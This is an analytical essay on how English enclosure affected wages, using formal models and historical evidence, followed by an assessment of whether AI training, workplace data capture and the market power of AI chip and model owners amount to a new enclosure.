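Population growth makes the effect of enclosure hard to isolate. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 percent a year, about three times as fast as in the previous seventy years. Crafts calculates that growth this fast would have cut real wages by about 25 percent in the pre-industrial economy, so he considers even a 12 percent rise a good result. Crafts and Mills (2023), in *Considering the counterfactual*, estimate that wages could hold steady with population growth of up to 0.4 percent a year before 1760 and up to 1.5 percent afterward. If wages fell in a village after enclosure, it may simply have been because more young men were looking for work.

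The wars with France, which lasted with short breaks from 1793 to 1815, make it harder to isolate enclosure's effect on wages. Expensive grain lowered real wages in every village and gave landowners a reason to enclose, so low real wages and new enclosures would have appeared together even if neither caused the other. The army also took men off the farms, which helped those who stayed to find work. After 1815, soldiers came home just as farming went into a depression. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, helped keep bread expensive until 1846.

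Cottage industry was declining in the same period. Many rural women spun yarn at home, and in some families this earned more than their farm work. As spinning machines spread, these women looked for farm work instead, which held down women's pay. Many rural textile trades had disappeared by the 1830s. A family in the 1790s might have lost its cow and its spinning income within a few years, and a historian who knew only about the enclosure could easily blame it for both losses.

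To separate enclosure from these other causes, historians could compare wage changes in enclosed villages with those in similar open villages, much as Heldring and colleagues did for rents. They would also need to know how many days people worked.

### Which wage claims have support

There is good evidence that British real wages grew slowly in the early 19th century, a period known as Engels' pause, although historians disagree about how far they fell behind output. Southern farm workers also had less work than northern ones and usually lower cash wages, and women's pay fell relative to men's. But none of this shows that enclosure was an important cause. The timing of Engels' pause and the falling share of income that went to rent suggest that enclosure was not an important cause of the pause.

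The more specific claims about enclosure and wages remain largely untested. Chambers may have been right that enclosed farms needed more labor, at least where farmers grew turnips and plowed up uncultivated land. Snell may have been right that farm workers became less secure, and the Hammonds that laborers without common rights had to accept worse pay. These could all be true in different villages, or in the same village at different times of year.

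Farm account books that record workers' names and the days they worked could help test these explanations. If enclosed farms needed more labor, both daily wages and days worked should have risen compared with nearby open villages. If they needed less, both should have fallen. If enclosure mainly took away people's other ways of making a living, they should have worked more days for lower daily pay.

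## A model of when workers gain or lose from enclosure

Enclosure can make a country richer and its workers poorer, even if every displaced villager finds a job. The economist Martin Weitzman proved a version of this in 1974. He compared land that anyone could use with the same land under private owners who ran it efficiently, and found that workers were always better off under free access, although it wasted labor.

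On open land, people share what they produce, so each gets the average product (total output divided by the number of workers). A private owner hires another worker only if that worker adds more than the wage, so the wage settles at the marginal product, the amount the last worker adds. On a fixed area of land, each extra worker adds less than the one before, so the marginal product is below the average. The owner collects the difference as rent.

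A short proof in *The distributive impact of privatization*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, shows that workers lose from privatization because owners both pay less and hire fewer people. Weitzman thought workers without property had good reason to oppose efficient reforms of this kind "unless they get a specific kickback in one form or another."

Cohen and Weitzman (1975) applied the theory to England. In one of their examples, five laborers can work in either of two villages. Village A has better land but gets crowded quickly. Under communal use, three laborers settle in A and two in B, and each gets 6 units of food. If one laborer moved from A to B, output would fall by 2 units in A and rise by 4.5 in B. But he stays in A because his share would drop from 6 to 5.5 if he moved.

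Private owners would employ two men in A and three in B. Output rises from 30 units to 32.5, but the wage is only 4, so the laborers get 20 units between them and the owners get 12.5.

In this model, wages fall even if landowners spend all their rent on servants, builders and local goods. If any village employs at least as many people on the land as before, its last worker adds less than the old average product, and that amount sets the wage everywhere. If every village employs fewer, the total harvest is smaller, so the workers can't all eat as well as they did when they shared the whole of a larger one.

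Cohen and Weitzman thought this supported Marx, who had described enclosure as both a source of progress and a disaster for the people it displaced. They used it to explain why real wages fell between about 1500 and 1700. But they conceded that population growth could also explain lower wages, higher rents and crowded open villages, so these facts alone can't show that enclosure was responsible. They also expected enclosure to bring poor, empty land into use, but de Meza and Gould (1985), in *Free access vs private ownership*, found that it could either increase or reduce the use of poor land.

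The result depends on two assumptions that don't fit 18th-century England well. One is that anyone could join an open village and take an equal share. Cohen and Weitzman found no evidence that medieval villagers tried to keep newcomers out, but by the 18th century many villages limited grazing to people with recognized rights and fined anyone else. The other is that enclosure didn't make the land itself more productive. In their model, output rises only because workers move to where they are more useful, which leaves out turnips, drains and the other improvements that agricultural reformers cared about.

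Without these assumptions, workers don't always lose. *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource* (De Meza and Gould, 1987) describes several cases in which everyone who loses free access ends up better off without compensation, even if the new owners also gain monopoly power.

### How large the gain has to be

Baker and Conning (2025), in *A Model of Enclosures*, let the productivity gain vary and allow for villagers who were already paying something for their land. Four quantities matter:

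- **α** is labor's share in production, the fraction of output that competitive farms pay in wages. Land earns the rest, 1 − α.
- **θ** is productivity on enclosed land relative to open land. If θ is 1.2, the same land and labor produce 20 percent more after enclosure.
- **μ** is the share of the land's rent that users were already paying before enclosure. It is 0 if they used the land free and 1 if they paid its full value.
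- **τ** is the share of the lost rent that enclosers must pay to the people they displace.

Set the village's original output at 1. Labor's contribution is α, and the workers receive all of it. The land's contribution is 1 − α. They pay a fraction μ of that in rent and keep the rest:

income before enclosure = α + (1 − μ)(1 − α) = 1 − μ(1 − α)

Once all the land is enclosed, output is θ. Workers receive only labor's share of it:

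income after enclosure = αθ

Without compensation, they gain only if αθ is greater than 1 − μ(1 − α). Dividing both sides by α gives the condition:

θ > 1/α − μ(1 − α)/α

In Weitzman's case, μ = 0 and θ = 1, and workers' income falls from 1 to α. If μ = 1, workers were already paying full rent before enclosure, so they have no rent left to lose and any rise in productivity raises their income.

The table uses α = 0.5 and two values of θ from the dispute over farm output: 1.45, the headline wheat yield estimate, and 1.075, the gain implied by rents on charity land.

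| Rent already paid (μ) | Productivity (θ) | θ needed for a gain | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| 0 | 1.075 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 1.45 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.725 |
| 0.8 | 1.075 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Workers who had used the land for free lose under either estimate. Workers who had been paying 80 percent of its rent gain about a fifth under the higher estimate and lose about a tenth under the lower one.

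Compensation could offset the loss of 0.275 for workers in the first row. The rent they used to keep was worth 0.5, so they would break even at τ = 0.275/0.5 = 0.55.

The result also depends on α. Baker and Conning draw their diagrams with α at two-thirds, where workers who had free land need a gain of 50 percent to break even, rather than 100 percent. If land's share is 30 percent, as McCloskey assumed, α is 0.7 and they need only 43 percent, so they would come out very slightly ahead with θ at 1.45. But the other 70 percent also covered seed, horses and the farmer's own living, so 0.7 is probably too high for labor alone.

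### What the historical disputes decide

The argument over common rights and customary rents is largely about μ. Allen's open-field farmers paid about a third of their surplus in rent. With α at 0.5, they would need a productivity gain of about two-thirds to be better off after enclosure. Clark's method assumes that tenants paid roughly what their land was worth, so μ would be close to 1 and almost any gain would leave them better off.

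Both of those cases concern farmers. Most of the laborers Shaw-Taylor studied had no common rights, so they already lived on wages alone, as if μ were 1. Neeson's commoners had land or grazing that cost them little, so their μ was much lower. If θ is 1.2, a laborer's income rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while the income of a commoner who had paid no rent falls from 1 to 0.6. The laborer may not get this gain, though, because the commoner may now be competing for the same jobs.

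Who received the rent also matters. Villagers who paid a landlord were already giving up that money before enclosure. But if they paid the village, which spent the rent on a bull or on poor relief, enclosure took that income too, and villagers as a group would need as large a productivity gain to benefit as if they had paid nothing.

So whether workers gained or lost, and by how much, depends on the disputed history. The model implies that they gained if enclosure raised productivity by 45 percent and most villagers had already lost their rights, but that they lost a lot if the lower estimate is right and many villagers still had cheap land.

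### Yields and productivity

The wheat yield estimate is a poor substitute for θ, because yields also rise when farmers use more labor. With α at 0.5, suppose output per acre rises 20 percent after enclosure and the farmer employs 20 percent more labor per acre. Then:

θ = 1.20 ÷ 1.20^0.5 = 1.095

Less than half of the increase in yield is a gain in productivity.

The error can also run the other way. If yields stay the same and the farm employs 20 percent fewer workers, θ is about 1.12. Wheat yields also count only the acres under wheat, so a farm that starts planting its fallow land could produce much more food in total with no change in its wheat yield. To estimate θ, historians would need records of the whole farm's output and the days people worked on it, and few English farms left both.

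### Why owners may enclose too much or too little

A landowner deciding whether to enclose compares the rent with the cost of fences, lawyers and surveyors. The most profitable choice for the landowner may not be the best one for the economy as a whole.

In this example, there are many identical open plots, each with 100 workers who produce 100 units of food and pay no rent. Enclosing a plot costs 30 units and does not raise productivity (θ = 1), and α is still 0.5. The first landowner to enclose must pay a wage of 1 unit, because workers can get that on open land. At that wage, the owner earns the most by employing 25 people. They produce 50 units and receive 25 in wages, which leaves the owner 25, less than the cost of enclosing.

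If everyone else has already enclosed, the wage is only 0.5. An owner who encloses can then employ 100 people, who produce 100 units and receive 50. That leaves 50 for the owner, or 20 after the cost of enclosing. So no owner gains by enclosing alone, but each gains if all the others enclose too. The economy produces no more food than before, fencing has used up 30 units a plot, and the workers' income has halved.

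Baker and Conning show that such a race to enclose can begin suddenly after a small change in population or costs. Each enclosure pushes people onto the remaining open land, which lowers what they can earn there and makes labor cheaper for the next encloser. The race can begin even if enclosure makes land slightly less productive. An owner who had to compensate the users for their lost rent, worth 50 units a plot in this example, would have no reason to start enclosing.

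Better farming in the open fields can also lead to enclosure, because it makes the land worth more to whoever can claim its rent, while the cost of fencing stays the same. Baker and Conning interpret Allen's account this way. The mechanism would explain why landlords enclosed open fields that were already doing well.

When θ is above the level at which workers gain, owners may enclose too little. Suppose enclosure triples productivity, far more than anyone has claimed for English farms. The first owner to enclose would employ 225 people on a plot that had 100, and earn 225 units in rent. If enclosing costs 250 units, the owner won't do it. But drawing the extra 125 people from other plots would relieve crowding there and raise workers' incomes by about 62 units in total. The full benefit would be about 287 units, more than the cost, but the owner can't collect the workers' part.

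Compensation doesn't solve this second problem and can make it worse by adding to the encloser's costs. In the model, private decisions lead to the best outcome for the whole economy only when users of the commons pay its full rent and enclosers pay full compensation.

### When one owner controls the land

A single owner of all the land would take account of how enclosure affects wages everywhere. In the example with no productivity gain, separate landowners might never start enclosing, because each would lose money by going first. A single owner would enclose everything immediately, because doing so halves the wage and yields a profit of 20 units a plot.

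This resembles a plan by Edward Gibbon Wakefield, a 19th-century promoter of British colonies. Wakefield complained that wages in the colonies were too high because laborers could easily get farms of their own. He wanted the authorities to claim the unoccupied land and sell it at a "sufficient price," high enough to keep settlers working for wages longer. Marx cited the plan as an admission that capitalism needed workers with no other way to make a living. Organized squatters prevented the high price in South Australia and New Zealand, but governments in parts of Africa and Latin America restricted small farmers' access to land much more severely.

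If enclosure greatly raises productivity, a single owner has the opposite incentive. Suppose again that enclosure triples productivity, but now costs 120 units a plot. Separate owners would enclose everything, since even the last plot would earn 150. A single owner would stop at about 79 percent, because each further enclosure would add more to the wages the owner pays on the other plots than the new plot is worth. Leaving the rest unenclosed increases the owner's profit by only about 4 percent and leaves workers with 1.41 units each instead of 1.50.

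Baker and Conning compare this with the economist Alain de Janvry's 1981 argument about Latin America. He thought large commercial farms benefited when peasants stayed on insecure, unproductive land nearby, because this kept the peasants' labor cheap.

Few English landowners had this kind of power over wages. Even in Barton-upon-Humber, where three people held most of the land, a laborer could look for work in the next parish. To set wages as the model describes, an owner would have to control most of the land within the workers' reach.

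### Land certificates in Mexico

Mexico provides a modern test of the claim that insecure rights keep too many people on the land. Between 1914 and 1992, the government gave land to farming communities called *ejidos*. Members had their own plots but couldn't legally sell or rent them, and could lose any plot they left uncultivated for two years in a row. A family that moved to the city therefore risked losing its land without compensation. From 1993 to 2006, a national program issued certificates of ownership to more than 3.6 million families, who could then leave without losing their plots.

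*Delinking Land Rights from Land Use* (de Janvry, Emerick and colleagues, 2015) compares communities that received certificates earlier with those that received them later. Certified households were 28 percent more likely to have a member who had migrated, an increase of 1.5 percentage points relative to an average of 5.3 percent. In census data, certification reduced a community's population by about 4 percent. The area of cultivated land hardly changed, because the remaining farmers ran larger farms.

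The researchers found no sign that certificates mattered less in villages that the government had randomly chosen for cash grants. Certificates should have mattered less there if families had simply used money from selling land to pay for the move, since people in those villages already had some money. Populations had also changed at similar rates in both groups of communities during the 1980s, before the certificate program began.

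This is good evidence that the old rules had kept people farming who would rather have worked elsewhere. Baker and Conning also consider it consistent with a productivity gain too small to benefit workers, but it is weak evidence for that, because a family that can keep its land while earning wages in the city has a reason to leave whatever happens to farm productivity.

Mexico's land certificates went to the people already farming the land, who became its owners and kept the rent. De Janvry and colleagues found that household spending on things other than food rose. These families were in a much better position than an English cottager who had grazed a cow without a legal right, so we can't learn from Mexico what happens to people who lose land without compensation.

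### What the model leaves out

The basic version has no industry, so everyone who leaves the commons has to work on enclosed land or crowd onto the land that is still open. If a nearby cotton mill will hire anyone who applies at a wage of 0.8, enclosure can't push workers' incomes down to 0.725. Baker and Conning add manufacturing near the end of their paper, but they don't work out how large a productivity gain workers would then need. Their extension also takes the price of manufactured goods from world markets, so it can't show how enclosure affects that price.

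The basic model also leaves out cheaper food, because its economy produces only one good. A weaver in Leeds who had never used a common would benefit if enclosed farms sold grain for less. Cohen and Weitzman include other goods, but they predict that food becomes more expensive relative to manufactures because they assume no improvement in farming. A large enough rise in farm productivity could make food relatively cheaper instead. Some of the gains from enclosure may therefore have gone to people far from any enclosed village, and a comparison of villagers' incomes would miss those gains.

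The model also holds population fixed, although growth like England's would have made enclosure more profitable and lowered wages. It keeps labor's share, α, the same before and after enclosure, though a new technology could change that share.

The model compares one settled state with another and ignores the time between them. If a laborer spent three years on poor relief before finding steady work, the model would count only his final wage. It also assumes that everyone who wants a job has one, in winter as well as at harvest. And it measures well-being only by income, so it treats a family that earns slightly more after enclosure as better off, even if the family works many more days and can no longer refuse a bad job.

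## The case that AI is a new enclosure

Writers were comparing intellectual property with enclosure two decades before they applied the comparison to AI. In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain*, the legal scholar James Boyle (2003) used the comparison to describe how the law came to treat far more of what people create as property during the 20th century.

Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, thinks stronger intellectual property only partly resembles enclosure. It is hard to show that it upended anyone's way of life, and it may have helped some writers and artists earn a living. Programmers even used copyright to protect shared software. The GNU General Public License lets anyone change a program but requires them to license any version they distribute on the same terms. Williams believes AI resembles enclosure more closely.

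### Scientists as commoners

Williams treats the scientific literature as a commons that researchers build together. They largely choose their own topics, and reviewers and editors decide what to let in. Wikipedia and open-source software work similarly. In his view, these commons survived because nobody could turn them into private wealth on a large scale. A film company could make money from Sherlock Holmes, but not from all of human culture at once.

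AI companies now can, Williams argues, because they train their models on roughly the whole internet. He cites a 2025 analysis by Kandpal and Raffel, who estimated that paying people to write the training text would be the largest cost of building a model. The companies hope for revenue in the trillions of dollars. Williams estimates that the people who created the material are getting back an amount in the low billions, mostly from one copyright settlement.

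He concludes that the text accounts for most of a model's value. But the cost of writing something doesn't show how much it adds to a product. Much of this text was online for years before anyone had the chips and training methods to build a capable model from it, and those were just as necessary. Williams also notes that competing companies train on the same public collections of web pages, so none of them has fenced off the text.

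He concedes that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched," but still calls the result theft, following the historian E. P. Thompson, who described English enclosure as "class robbery." He also repeats the older account that displaced commoners became the factory workforce, which the migration evidence hardly supports.

Williams makes a stronger case when he describes how AI affects the people who maintain these commons. Open-source volunteers now sort through large numbers of worthless code changes and reports of security flaws. Wikipedia has banned nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. The main online repository for computer science papers changed its rules after receiving many poor review articles, and later limited how many papers people could submit. Williams also cites a count of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles published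 in 2025.

Articles are non-rival, but time spent reviewing one submission can't be spent on another. Suppose volunteers can check 100 submissions a month and receive 90 good ones and 10 bad ones. If the number of bad ones rises to 110 and nobody can spot them at a glance, the volunteers will check only about 45 of the good ones.

This harm looks more like overgrazing than enclosure, since it comes from letting too many people in. The repository's limit on submissions works like a stint, a village's limit on grazing.

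AI also adds to the commons. Williams mentions its new results in mathematics, but objects that scholars mostly don't work for profit, while AI companies want to make fortunes. That difference matters for fairness, but mathematicians can use a new proof no matter who profited from the software that found it.

### Fences around models and websites

Sam Lanfranco, an emeritus professor at York University, applied the comparison to restrictions on open-weight models in *The AI Enclosure Movement*, published by CircleID in July 2026. He thinks opponents of open-source AI want to monopolize a shared resource, as English landowners did, and he doubts their claim that open models would help China. Engineers around the world jointly maintain much of the internet's core software, and he expects closed AI to stunt this kind of innovation.

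Lanfranco gives only one of the landowners' reasons for enclosing the commons, which was to keep their better livestock from breeding with poorer farmers' animals. But a ban on open-weight models would resemble enclosure in a way that training doesn't, because it would stop people from doing something they can do now. A company that had built its product on an open-weight model couldn't get the next version, though it could keep running the copy it had downloaded, whereas an English cottager had no copy of the common to fall back on.

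Website owners are also trying to fence off their pages from the automated programs that collect AI training data. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) describes their methods, which include posted instructions, stricter terms of service, and tricks that make pages useless for training. These measures can also block people who collect web pages for public, noncommercial purposes. Some companies also claim exclusive rights to train AI on digitized copies of public-domain books.

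These are clear cases of people losing access to something they used to share. But website owners imposed many of these restrictions to defend themselves against AI companies, so the comparison with landlords who fenced land for their own profit is imperfect.

People who want to run AI as a commons have proposed publicly funded compute, openly licensed models, and cooperatives that control their members' data (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*).

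### Recording people at work

Much of what people know about their jobs isn't on the internet, and some employers have begun to record it. In April 2026 Meta told its US employees that it would track their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta To Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements To Train AI Models* (2026). Meta's technology chief described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it, in a memo quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

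More than 1,500 people signed a petition against Meta's program. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that Meta then let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later in June, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Meta would pause the whole program for an unknown period.

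An employer can also collect expertise without tracking keystrokes. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support worker who replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs the correction, and a quality team saves it as a model answer. The company then uses it to train the next assistant. Each step makes it harder to trace the correction to the worker or remove it.

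When the worker leaves, they keep their judgment but lose the assistant they helped improve, which the company can go on using. The example is hypothetical, but its first steps resemble a real case that Ekelhart and colleagues cite. A company gave more than 5,000 support workers an assistant trained on the conversations of its most successful staff. Productivity rose 15 percent on average, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most.

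Companies have always kept some of what their employees worked out. Ekelhart and colleagues accept that such an assistant belongs partly to the employer. The company paid for the work, and the assistant may contain clients' secrets. A cottager's right to graze a cow had no such link to an employer.

Workers can also withhold some of their knowledge. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, showed two groups of American workers videos about what AI can do, but told only one group that companies can train it on records of people's work. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes a later version of the study, in which the researchers offered 971 people a $10 bonus for the use of their past survey answers. Of those told about the training, 41 percent refused, compared with 25 percent of the others.

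Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, studied a task closer to real work. They had 61 professionals handle a simulated problem, such as a private complaint about a manager, and used AI to turn each person's answers into reusable advice. When the advice was for human colleagues, 30 of 31 people agreed to share it, compared with 23 of 30 when it was for AI systems. Most people in both groups agreed, but the groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

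### If copying takes nothing away

The main objection to calling any of this enclosure is that copying leaves the original in place. Unlike a cottager who lost the common, a scientist whose paper went into a training set can still use the paper, and so can everyone else.

People who see AI as enclosure can reply that a commons needs upkeep. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but Garrido-Merchán points out that somebody has to check, document and host it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) adds that people often create public knowledge as a by-product of their own learning. A programmer who gets stuck posts a question, and the answer helps others with the same problem. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer stays private.

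Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, shows the clearest decline. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity there fell 25 percent relative to other websites after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Xue and colleagues compared different parts of the site and found an average fall of 14 percent. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which compiles these estimates, notes that the 25 percent estimate would also include the effects of any other problem that affected only Stack Overflow.

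Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, examined which kinds of questions disappeared. They used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions made up 33.5 percent of the total before ChatGPT's release and about 6.7 percent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent. The larger share doesn't necessarily mean that people asked more advanced questions, because the number of advanced questions still fell if the total fell by more than 72 percent.

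Stack Overflow lost easy questions mainly in topics that already had plenty of them. Another explanation of loops adds little to a site that already has a thousand, so Stack Overflow may have lost many more questions than useful answers.

Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums, shows no such decline. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities where people ask for practical information, such as legal or technical advice, with 90 hobby communities. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT to the same months a year later, posts in the informational communities rose 5.1 percent relative to the hobby ones. They could rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. They also found little sign that AI-written posts were making up for a drop in human ones.

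They then repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed. Some of the differences they found were as large as the effects other researchers had attributed to ChatGPT, which is a good reason to distrust studies without a comparison group. But their main comparison ends in May 2023, when many people had not yet started using chatbots.

For Wikipedia, the best evidence concerns readers. In May 2024 Google began showing all American users AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers above the search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions. Most readers of the German versions were in countries that didn't yet have the feature by default.

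Monthly search visits to the average English article fell 15.7 percent, from 4,222 to 3,559. Visits to its German version fell 10.8 percent, from 624 to 557. Relative to the German versions, the English articles lost about 5.5 percent of their search visits. A similar comparison with French gives 4.8 percent. The researchers estimate the total loss at about 100 million visits a month.

Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. But visits to German Wikipedia fell about two-thirds as much as visits to the English one, so that much of the English fall must have had other causes, perhaps including the time of year.

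Wikipedia could lose readers without losing editors. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects of generative AI on Wikipedia editing as muted. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) finds only loose evidence that page views fell after ChatGPT's release.

Commercial publishers have more to lose, because many depend on visitors for advertising and subscriptions. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a two-week experiment with 1,000 people in which AI Overviews substantially reduced clicks to other websites. But Reddit seems to have benefited. Another study found that AI Overviews raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12 percent, possibly because the summaries often link to the site.

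Shared knowledge can decay without anyone fencing it off, but the evidence is much stronger for Stack Overflow than for Wikipedia or Reddit.

### Skills that lose their price

AI training can reduce what anyone will pay for a person's skills, even when it leaves those skills intact. An illustrator can draw as well as before but may find fewer buyers. *Dream machine* (2026), which also calls AI an enclosure of knowledge, describes a Stanford study of an online image platform. After AI-generated images arrived, the number of human-made ones fell sharply, and buyers preferred the AI ones.

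*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) models the same kind of loss for employees. AI makes the knowledge that people learn from books and courses less scarce, so schooling adds less to their pay. What they learn through practice is harder to replace. In the model, average pay in an occupation can rise or fall. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, also expect mixed effects. AI could make many people's expertise less valuable but also let more people do skilled work in fields such as health care and law.

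Cullen and colleagues explain how training can lower wages even when nobody loses a job. In their model, an employer who has recorded people's work can use AI to get part of it done without them. The employer then has a better outside option of its own. If the two sides split the gain from working together equally:

wage = worker's outside option + ½ × (output − worker's outside option − employer's outside option)

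In this example, a worker and an employer together produce 100.

| | Worker's outside option | Employer's outside option | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 0 | 70 |
| Worker loses a common right | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Employer gets AI | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| All employers get AI | 20 | 20 | 50 |

Enclosure and AI can reduce the wage by the same amount, but a worker whose employer adopts AI can still leave and earn 40 elsewhere. That protection weakens when other employers also adopt AI and offer less, as in the last row.

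The wage can also rise. If AI increases the joint output of the worker and employer from 100 to 130, and the worker's outside option stays at 40, the wage rises to 75. In this model, the worker gains as long as AI adds more to joint output than to what the employer can produce alone.

This result does not depend on whether the AI company had permission to use the training material. If it had paid every author, the employer's outside option would be just as good and the wage cut just as large. A worker who refused to share anything would still face the cut, as long as the AI company could learn the job from somebody else.

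Owning their data may not help workers much. Suppose a company employs ten support agents and needs recordings from only one of them to train its AI. No single agent can charge much, because the company can turn to the other nine. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers can end up worse off than without AI, since each sale strengthens the company's position against the other workers. They do better if they bargain over their data together.

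But the model has only one company, and bargaining together would achieve little if the company could buy similar recordings elsewhere. A market for such knowledge already exists. Rutgers describes a 2026 study in which Wolfe and Dangol examined firms that collect data from experts to train AI. Each expert may gain from the sale, but the sale could lower what others in the profession earn.

Self-employed people can also come to need an AI owner's permission to maintain their income. Suppose a translator earns $200 a day by translating five pages at $40 each. With AI, translators can do fifteen pages a day, and competition pushes the price down to $20 a page. She now earns $300 a day with AI, before paying for it. Without it she earns $100, half her previous income, even though she is as skilled as before. How much of the $200 difference between working with and without AI the owner can take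 depends on whether she can switch to another model, including a free one.

A programmer's position is closest to the cottager's if the free alternatives to AI also disappear. A programmer working without AI can still read old answers on Stack Overflow, but they won't cover a tool released next year. If few people post public answers about new tools, the programmer will have lost a resource and not just its market value. Researchers could test this by comparing how many common questions about new programming tools got a public answer within a year of the tool's release, before and after ChatGPT.

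## Whether AI owners can charge rent as landowners did

The translator who earns $300 a day with AI and $100 without it may have several models to choose from. Suppose a rival company's model costs $10 a day and is slightly worse than the leading one, so she would earn $290 with it. With an open-weight model, which is worse still, she would earn $255 and pay $5 a day for computing.

| Best alternative to the leading model | What she would keep | Most the leading model's owner can charge |
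|---|---|---|
| Rival company's model | $280 | $20 |
| Open-weight model | $250 | $50 |
| No AI | $100 | $200 |

If the leading model costs $10 a day to run, its owner's rent is $10 a day while the rival is in business, $40 if the open-weight model is the only alternative left, and $190 if both disappear. The open-weight model limits the price even if the customer never uses it.

In 1817, the economist David Ricardo explained the rent on a good field as the difference between its harvest and what the same work would produce on the worst land worth farming. The rent AI owners could charge would depend on how large the equivalent difference is for AI and how long it lasts.

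### Why land earned rent

English landowners could collect rent year after year because nobody could make more land. When grain prices were high, people plowed up heath and meadow, but even a rich farmer couldn't add an acre of good soil to a parish. Also, only one farmer at a time could use each acre, and a landlord could go to court to remove a tenant who didn't pay.

The state also protected landowners from substitutes. Bread could be made from foreign wheat as easily as from English wheat, so the Corn Laws supported English rents by restricting grain imports.

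AI depends on several kinds of asset, and they differ a great deal on these points.

| Asset | Can others make more? | Does one user leave less for others? | Can the owner keep people out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Chips | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Data centers | Yes, where there is land and power | Yes | Yes |
| Trained models | Yes, at great expense | No, except for the chips they run on | Only if the model is closed |
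| Applications | Yes | No | Yes, but customers can leave |
| Data | Often | No | Only if it is private |

Chips and data centers look most like land, except that companies can build more of them. Economists call the income from such an asset a quasi-rent, a term from Alfred Marshall. The owner collects it until supply catches up with demand.

### Chips

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has the profits one would expect of a landlord. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. Its operating income, before tax, was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of sales, and its net income was $65.3 billion.

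Nvidia would keep some of this profit even with strong competition. Suppose rivals held its profit to 20 cents per dollar of sales. Its costs for the quarter were $38.3 billion, so it would have sold the same goods for about $48 billion. Customers paid $68 billion more than that. The 20 cents is an assumption, and part of the $68 billion is a reward for risky research in earlier years, but the rent is very large on almost any assumption.

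Nvidia, however, is expanding its supply quickly, while no landlord could double the size of an estate in a year to meet demand. Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year, but its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods) rose only from 73.4 to 74.8 percent. If higher prices alone had doubled revenue, the margin would have risen to about 87 percent. So unless Nvidia's costs per chip rose as fast as its prices, most of the growth came from selling more computing power.

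The margin may also have stopped rising. According to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter. Its supply commitments have grown from $279 billion to $390 billion.

Nvidia's customers are also unusually powerful. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its products in the quarter, just over half of its sales. Some of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips, whereas English tenants who thought their rent was too high couldn't make their own land. But designing a competitive chip takes years, and these efforts didn't lower Nvidia's gross margin over the past year.

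The same filing mentions an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. A chip seller has good reason to want free models to thrive, because everyone who runs an open-weight model needs chips, and the translator can pay more for computing if she pays less for the model.

### Data centers and the ground under them

Companies that make AI models rent much of their computing from cloud companies. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on the journalist Ed Zitron's reporting of OpenAI's audited accounts. Nearly half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it collected from its customers.

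Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised even larger payments. The prospectus it filed in October, before selling shares to the public, lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in total, with partners that include Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of this, or $441 billion, which is more than six years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion.

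These contracts protect the data center's owner as a long lease protected a landlord in a bad year. They don't show that the owner is earning rent, because a cloud company has heavy costs too. Tully reports that chips and other equipment make up around 80 percent of the cost of a data center, so much of what OpenAI paid Microsoft may have gone to Nvidia. Anthropic has started to buy the chips itself for some data centers that other companies operate.

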